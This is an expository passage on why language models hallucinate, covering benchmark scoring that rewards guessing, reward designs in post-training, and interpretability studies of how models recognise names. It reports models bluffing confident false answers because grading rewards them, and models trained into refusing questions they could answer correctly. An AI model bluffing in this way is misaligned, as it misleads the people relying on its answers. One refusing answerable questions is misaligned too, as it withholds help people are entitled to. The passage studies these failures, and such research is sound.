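In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that such checks miss. They took wrong answers produced by greedy decoding and had the model answer the same questions 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this pattern holds, randomness explains a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

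When the wrong answers were all self-consistent, semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones in only 36–54% of pairs, compared with 82–92% when the wrong answers varied. This follows partly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary. The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 90% at T = 1 and a single rival has the other 10%. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to almost 99%, and all 15 repeats agree with it 83% of the time, compared with 21% at T = 1. Some errors that are self-consistent at a low temperature would therefore vary at a higher one.

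The models tested rarely shared self-consistent errors, which suggests that most of these errors are not common misconceptions, since models that learned from similar text should share those. A Llama model with 70 billion weights consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model with 14 billion weights had made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is a failure of recall like those that Ruscio and Thompson studied, in which a wrong token scored higher than the right one without any random draw.

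A model can even give a stable wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, once under greedy decoding and five times at T = 0.5. They then changed the prompt around each question, for example by adding an introduction from a child who wanted help with a school project, and kept the cases in which greedy decoding now gave a wrong answer. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the runner-up and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold for certainty.

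Post-training seems to raise the probability that models give to such errors. About a fifth of the wrong answers from the base version of one Mistral model had a first token with a probability of at least 0.5, while in the assistant version about the same share had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. At that level, sampling would rarely produce a different answer, so lowering the temperature or comparing several samples would help little. When the researchers tested three filters for uncertain answers, the one based on how much samples varied let the most false answers through.

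Chance cannot explain these errors, because many of them recurred under a second prompt, about two students taking a test. When the assistant version of Mistral answered trivia questions, 36% of the questions with a high-certainty error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. It is less clear how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the prompt about the students contained deliberate spelling mistakes and a statement that guessing was better than not answering.

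## The view that training and tests teach models to guess

Rarity, lossy storage, failed recall and random sampling explain why a model fails to produce the right answer, but they explain less well why an assistant gives a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know". A base model imitates text whose writers seldom say they don't know, so it seldom does either. Post-training could change that, yet assistants still make up facts. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade their models, which they compare to exam grading.

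### Why a guess pays

When a blank and a wrong answer both get no points, a student who wants the highest mark should answer every question, because a guess might be right. On written exams this leads to bluffing. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI adds that bluffs are often very specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

Most tests of language models work the same way, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

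p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which beats the 0 for abstaining whenever p is above zero. That is the whole proof. At least one answer always has such a chance, because the number of plausible answers is finite and one of them is right. Over 1,000 birthdays that a model has never learned, guessing earns 2.7 points on average and produces about 997 false answers.

A penalty changes the sum. If each wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

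p − L × (1 − p),

which is above zero only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). This is the threshold, t. With a penalty of 3, t is 0.75. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% the average is +0.2, and it should answer.

An examiner can also choose the threshold t first and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which gives 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

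Some exams for people already deduct points for wrong answers. The preprint lists India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering therefore raised a test-taker's expected score only if they were more than 20% confident, and 20% is also the chance that a blind guess is right.

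### What the leading benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, OpenAI reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards. The others were SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but its main score is accuracy.

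The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An invented answer may therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know". Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

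Several tests for hallucination exist, but according to the preprint, they can't fix the problem while nearly all other tests give a model fewer points for abstaining than for guessing. By contrast, one test is enough to stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests. A model that never guesses will rank below an otherwise identical model that always does, however well it scores on the one test that rewards abstaining. OpenAI therefore wants to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

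OpenAI's web article gives an example from its own models on SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Its guess rate was 99%, against 33% for the newer model. A penalty of 0.04 points per error would bring their scores level, and a penalty of 1 point would give o4-mini a score of −0.51 and the newer model −0.04. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in more than their readiness to guess, but it shows that a model may gain little accuracy from a very large number of guesses.

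### Stating the rule in the question

A fixed penalty also has problems. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used a test in 2026 that takes off one point per error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. A model that is right more than half the time on some kind of question should still guess on every question of that kind. The penalty is also the same for every error, though some errors are much worse than others. In Kalai's example, getting an elevator's capacity wrong is worse than getting PGGB wrong.

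The preprint from OpenAI proposes that each question state its own threshold and penalty. If a test leaves them out, no single model can be best at every threshold, because a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low. A model that is given the threshold and penalty can adapt to them, so one model can be best at every threshold. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but the preprint describes this as impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Stating an arbitrary threshold at least makes the grading fair. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used a similar method earlier, putting the points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals in the prompt of multiple-choice questions.

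Kalai and colleagues tested stated scoring rules, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, on the four models they had tested on SimpleQA for the *Nature* article. They asked each question with and without the rule. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the guide to the code, gives the cost as about $2,800. It also lists OpenAI's model as GPT-5.2, whereas Horokh and Rizzo list it as GPT-5.

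The researchers also tested a simple safeguard. They had the model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If so, they kept the first answer, and otherwise they replaced it with "I don't know".

Under ordinary scoring, with no scoring rule stated in the question, the safeguard reduced false answers but also lowered accuracy, because some of the answers it removed were right. A developer who wanted to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated the rule and the researchers scored by it, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models.

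In their wording, abstaining earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. This is the penalty rule on another scale, since multiplying a penalty score by 1 − t and adding t gives the score under this rule. At a threshold of 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75 points and an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, so abstaining is again the better choice.

Without the safeguard, the models did not do well under this rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives their scores on the penalty scale, where a program that always says "I don't know" gets zero.

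| Model | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of them under ordinary scoring, had the lowest score at a penalty of 9. Its score of −1.50 means it answered between 17% and 25% of the questions incorrectly, depending on how many it answered correctly, although it was instructed to answer only if it was at least 90% sure.

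### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose. They may have applied the rule to decide when to answer, as a student would, or they may have reacted to any mention of abstaining. Moon tried to distinguish between these explanations using twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

With a stated threshold of 0.75, these models abstained on 20% of the questions. Moon then added one line to the prompt, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and abstention rose to 91%. Changing the threshold had little effect. With the added line, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already over 90% and had little room to rise. Without the line, there was plenty of room, but abstention fell by 5.5 points. On 40% of the questions, one model made switches such as abstaining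 at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one. In eight other models with up to 32 billion weights, changing the threshold with the line in place moved abstention by less than 5 points.

The models' poor judgement of their chances of being right can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. All but two of the larger models still barely took the threshold into account, and even those two hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

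Larger models seem to do somewhat better, though not consistently. Moon reports that the models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* refused more often as the penalty grew, but less often than would have maximized their score. They chose better between answering and refusing when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. In another study that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions under a confidence threshold of only 10%, which is far too cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% certain. The paper calls the study "penalty-blind".

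Assistants guess even when they are given a marking scheme that discourages it, so the exam analogy is misleading if it suggests that a model reads the scheme and calculates whether guessing is worthwhile. If grading has taught assistants to guess, it must have done so earlier, by shaping their weights during post-training.

### Copying answers the model doesn't know

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies that people have written. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley that this can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a writer knows or looks up a scientist's birthday and includes it in a reply. If the model's weights already hold the date, the model learns to state what it has stored. If they don't, the model can't get the date from its earlier training, but it can still learn to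 answer questions about birthdays with a date.

The writer can also make the opposite mistake by putting "I don't know" where the weights do hold the fact, which teaches the model to hold back answers it could have given. The writer can't avoid either error without knowing what is in the weights, and a reply that suits one model may be wrong for another.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the first half of this argument in 2024. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some covering facts it already knew and some covering new ones. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it began to give more wrong answers about facts it had known before. OpenAI's preprint describes the pattern as a hallucination rate that first falls and later rises. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage.

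A more recent experiment found a larger effect. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in several ways and tested it on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average results when the model had to answer from memory. The last column counts responses that were neither right nor wrong.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
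|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Copying right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Copying, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that spares abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training the model to copy right answers stopped it from abstaining altogether and even made it less accurate. For the version in the third row, the researchers first had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it was never right, they replaced the right answer with "I don't know". This cut false answers by a third or more, but it also cut right answers by over a third.

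### Rewarding only right answers

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. In the method Wei and colleagues used, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the average reward for those answers.

When the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, the model learns nothing from a group that contains only false answers and abstentions, because every reward is the same. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions score below average and become less likely. Training can therefore lower the rate of abstention but can never directly raise it. In the experiment, the rate soon fell to almost zero. *KARL* (2026) reports the same outcome for this kind of reward, along with better accuracy and a high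 rate of false answers.

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0. A false answer now scores worse than an abstention in the same group, so training favours "I don't know" when none of the model's attempts at a question are right. When some are right, it still favours the right answers over abstaining. This version gave false answers to 20.5% of the questions, compared with 63.3% under the two-way reward, but it also gave fewer right answers, 31.0% compared with 36.7%. Its guess rate was 30%.

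This is the best evidence for the view, because the two versions started from the same weights and only the grading of "I don't know" differed. Similarly, Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, gave 70.6% false answers under one reward and 12.9% under the other. Its right answers fell more than the first model's did, from 28.6% to 18.6%. These are small models, and developers of leading assistants don't publish their rewards in full. But if those developers reward only right answers, one would expect a model much like o4-mini, which abstained on 1% of SimpleQA.

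Human raters can also teach models to guess. Many developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. A rater who doesn't check an invented birthday has little reason to prefer the reply "I don't know".

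### When a reward for abstaining goes wrong

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the three-way reward, which gives credit for abstention, to 2019 work on question answering by Godin and colleagues. Giving credit for abstention can fail, though. *KARL* describes training runs in which a model abstained more and more in the early stages until it abstained on everything. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

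Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how this happens. They accept that the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues is right for a rational test-taker, but prove that training on it can produce a model that refuses nearly everything. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question at all, and q the probability that its answer would be right. The push that training gives to the model's tendency to answer is proportional to

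a × (1 − a) × [q − L × (1 − q)].

The part in square brackets is the average score for answering. If answering loses points on many training questions, training lowers the model's tendency to answer. Part of this tendency is common to all questions, so the model also starts to decline questions it could answer. Those questions should raise the tendency again, but their effect is multiplied by a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.008 when a is 0.008, and practically zero as a falls further. Developers usually also train the model to stay close to its original behavior, but the effect of that training shrinks by the same factor.

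Che and colleagues saw this in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the mix, which confirms that those questions caused the collapse. A version with 7 billion weights collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. During the collapse, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, which a developer might mistake for progress.

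The researchers built their training mix so that answering every question would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Freely worded refusals may behave differently. Still, it may be common for models to face questions where answering everything would lose points. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts one point for each error, on which at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models scored below zero. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the problem because their questions were easier for the model, or because it could look things up during part of the training.

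Comparing responses within a group causes a further problem when the model rarely answers. Each group then contains at most one answer among many abstentions, and dividing that answer's reward by the spread of rewards in the group cancels the size of the penalty. A 9-point penalty for an error has the same effect as a 1-point penalty, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.9 to 0.5. Wei and colleagues used a 1-point penalty, so their threshold was already 0.5.

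Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c. The reward for the report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. A developer applies the threshold for abstaining later, when people use the model.

Training that rewards a model for reporting its confidence accurately must also reward right answers. Otherwise, the model can get the full score of 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right, reported as 30%, averages only 0.79. Che and colleagues therefore add 2 points for a right answer, which raises the honest attempt's average to 1.39 and leaves the deliberate error at 1. In the small Qwen model, this raised accuracy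 from 43% to 69% and also improved calibration, although the researchers had to read the confidence from the model's internal vectors and did not test confidence stated in words.

Moon tried another way to train a model to follow the threshold, fine-tuning OLMo 3, which has 7 billion weights, on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, an easier threshold that was not in its training examples. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but that figure rose to 93% or more when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The model had learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt, so a harmless change of wording undid the training. Training on four thresholds gave more orderly results, but adding the same line undid those too.

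### How far the tests are to blame

The claim is that evaluations help hallucination survive post-training. They can't start it, because base models make up facts before anyone has graded them. OpenAI acknowledges in its web article that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

That claim covers both training rewards and leaderboards, which affect models differently. Rewards change a model's weights during training, and experiments by Wei and colleagues show how strongly. A leaderboard can affect a model only by influencing the people who choose the rewards or decide which version to release. OpenAI's preprint shows that leading benchmarks favour guessing and that Google and OpenAI publish their results on them, but it does not measure how much those results influence developers' decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini with slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA than its predecessor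 but a much lower error rate, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards.

Most of the ten benchmarks also have little to do with remembering facts, since they test mathematics, programming, reasoning and instruction following. They could explain an invented birthday only if the habit of always giving an answer carried over from a geometry problem to a question about a person. That is plausible, because a model uses the same weights for both, but the survey contains no evidence of it.

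In ordinary use, people who ask an assistant for a date almost never say how much harm a wrong one would do. Even a model that followed every stated threshold perfectly would need a default for questions that state none, and a benchmark with stated penalties doesn't settle what that default should be. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which is harmless to get wrong in idle conversation but not in a hospital that needs it to confirm a patient's treatment, even though the question can be word for word the same.

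## Does the model know that it is guessing?

A student who bluffs in an exam knows that the answer is a guess. If a language model has similar knowledge, developers could train it to act on that knowledge. Otherwise, no scoring rule can help it choose which questions to leave unanswered.

Researchers study whether the model's output or internal vectors contain a sign that an answer will be wrong, and whether that sign affects what the model writes. Knowing in this sense doesn't require the model to be conscious.

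### Predicting its own results

The first broad evidence came from Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights in two ways.

In one test, the model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gave to (A). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the rest. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. This uses some of the same information as semantic entropy, because it shows whether the model's answers agree.

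The models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when judging smaller models' answers than when judging their own. This may be because a model that assigns a false answer enough probability to write it also tends to rate it as plausible.

In the other test, the model had to predict its success before answering. The researchers had it answer each of many trivia questions 30 times and recorded the share of correct answers, so 20 correct answers gave a share of two thirds. They then added an output to the network and trained the model to predict this share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know".

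The model's P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" P(IK) rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to predict P(IK) only on questions without articles.

The usual measure of such predictions is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. For example, if three questions the model gets right have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two it gets wrong have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six possible pairs. The question the model gets right has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores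 give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it unchanged but alter their calibration.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model. The first column of results is for P(IK) trained only on trivia, and the second is for P(IK) trained on every task listed except the word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
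|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) worked well on trivia but carried over only partly to other tasks. If it reflected a general sense of what the model knows, it should have carried over better. The high figure for arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the model could simply have learned that sums with larger numbers are harder.

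### Reading the model or reading the question

P(IK) could be an estimate of how hard a question is for anyone, much as a teacher can often predict which questions a class will get wrong by noticing which ones are obscure. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that were about equally capable but had different pretraining data. The models were slightly better at predicting their own results than each other's, so P(IK) reflects something about the particular model.

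A stricter check compares a probe that reads the model's internal vectors with a classifier that sees only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes this comparison on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The probe read the model's state just before it wrote its first token. The classifiers used the question's wording and length, its subject, and how hard Kazei expected it to be. For Qwen3, which has 1.7 billion weights, the probe was at most 3 percentage points better than the best classifier at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, a difference within the noise.

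Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, gave a very different result. On two other sets of questions, the probe was 21–25 points better than the classifiers, and it kept about 81% of its advantage when Kazei tested it on questions from a different set. The number of weights does not seem to explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion gave much the same result as the smaller Qwen model. Kazei notes that the developers of Llama 3 trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, whereas the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such training. That training may have strengthened the signal, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

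A second study, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), also shows how little internal vectors can add. In a task where the right label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, the vectors raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. The identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.03 and 0.06.

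A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless researchers show how much of the score comes from the question. But Llama's result is hard to explain by the question alone, and it is consistent with evidence that models can contain hidden knowledge of which answers are right.

### How Claude recognises a name

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes at each step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question. The researchers used a second network to break the model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as sport or a first name. They then traced how features strengthened or suppressed one another as the model computed the next token.

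One of their examples was Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, it continued with "Pickleball", as one would expect from a base model. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

In the conversation, features related to sport still pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to conversations in general activate this group, so it seems to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names activated it further.

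When the prompt was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

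Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

If the account is broadly right, this assistant declines by default, and a false answer gets through when something wrongly switches the default off.

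### A familiar name and an unknown fact

The researchers found such a case by asking Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated "known answer" features in the question about Batson, the model invented a paper for him too. Haiku seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it also knew his papers.

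This may help explain why language models invent references. People often ask about authors whose names are common in the training text but whose exact titles the model has not stored well. The familiar name switches off the default, and the model then produces a title that fits the author's field.

A model can recognise a famous name and still get facts about it wrong. In a Polish study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 well-known names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The models' internal activity separated the well-known names from the obscure ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. Yet under a strict standard, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 well-known athletes, and the largest did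 so for 19. Under a looser standard that checked only for key facts, the counts were 6 and 33.

### The same signal in other models

Anthropic's work built on *Do I Know This Entity?*, an earlier study by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and repeated the work on a Llama model. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

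In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active for names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features showed this pattern for all four kinds of subject, and features like these were clearest in the middle layers.

The researchers found these features in the base model, before any training to decline questions, but the features also affected the assistant version. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the assistant decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. When the researchers removed that feature's direction from the weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had earlier declined to answer a question about. Post-training seems to have connected declining to a recognition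 signal that the base model already had.

The features also affected recall. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made later parts of the network draw less information from the name, where they normally get facts such as a player's team. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The artificial changes were also large, about twice the size of the vectors they altered.

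This recognition signal had only a slight effect on the model's answers about what it knew. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" followed by an unknown name, the model still favoured "Yes". Strengthening the recognition features shifted the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction.

The researchers also looked at only the questions that an assistant answered rather than declined. In an older Gemma model with 2 billion weights, they found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". So the model could give a false answer while a feature associated with not knowing was more active than usual.

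Kazei confirmed in 2026 that small models carry a signal of whether they are about to decline or to give a wrong answer. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, a probe told the two apart 7 and 16 points better than the question alone did. But the signal didn't reliably reflect ignorance, since Qwen3 had apparently learned to decline questions with recent dates rather than questions it couldn't answer. It declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them named a year. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

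Kazei then pushed Qwen3's internal vector toward declining. This could make every affected answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline, and the rest went back to answering. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left the right answers unchanged, so the push changed how the model began its reply but not which facts it could recall.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that refusals became more common as names became less well known, but that one group of models always produced a confident biography. Even if those models can recognise that a name is unfamiliar, this doesn't lead them to decline.

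### When knowledge changes and self-judgement doesn't

If a model could check its own knowledge directly, teaching it new facts should change its judgement of what it knows. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They compared these scores with the model's actual answers before and after fine-tuning it on new facts.

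For the last column of the results table, the researchers trained each updated model again, this time to judge which questions it could answer.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after training in judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
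| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, while the AUROC fell in six. The model with 3 billion weights had by far the largest drop: it gained 12 points of accuracy but lost almost all its ability to predict which questions it would get right. The two smallest models were already close to chance, so their AUROC had little room to fall, and the larger ones lost 0.04 or less. The result shows that a model's ability to judge its own answers does not automatically improve as it learns more, but it does not show that learning new facts usually destroys that ability.

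The method of teaching also matters. In a separate experiment on the model with 7 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 trivia questions lowered the AUROC on new questions from 0.688 to 0.519 and accuracy from 67% to 55%, so the training had damaged more than self-judgement. A gentler method, which corrected only the wrong part of the model's own responses, kept accuracy at 68%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.603.

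Fu and colleagues also looked for where in the network the model judges whether it knows something. They scrambled the name in a question, then restored the model's original internal state one layer at a time to see which layer brought the judgement back. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect, whereas earlier research had placed stored facts about a third of the way through. The judgement therefore seems to be a separate step from recall, which would explain why training can improve one and harm the other.

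The researchers borrow the term "feeling of knowing" from psychology, where it means a person's sense of whether they know an answer. In 1993 the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people infer this feeling from whatever comes to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. In a related theory, the familiarity of the question also contributes to the feeling. On that view, a familiar name can mislead people too, much as Karpathy's name misled Haiku. Fu and colleagues caution that their experiments do not show that models and people use the same process.

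The last column of the table is good evidence that a model can learn to judge itself. All seven models ended with a higher AUROC than they started with, even the two that started near chance. They already had the information but needed training to use it.

### Asking about things that don't exist

Another way to test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge is to ask it about something nobody could know. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They also combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any terms or names that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

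For each invented term, the researchers asked 23 models whether it existed, what it meant, when it dated from and where it was. Another language model then judged whether the model had declined to answer. Any other reply counted as a hallucination, because an invented term has no true details to report. None of the models reliably declined. The table shows the share of replies that were hallucinations for a sample of the terms.

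| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

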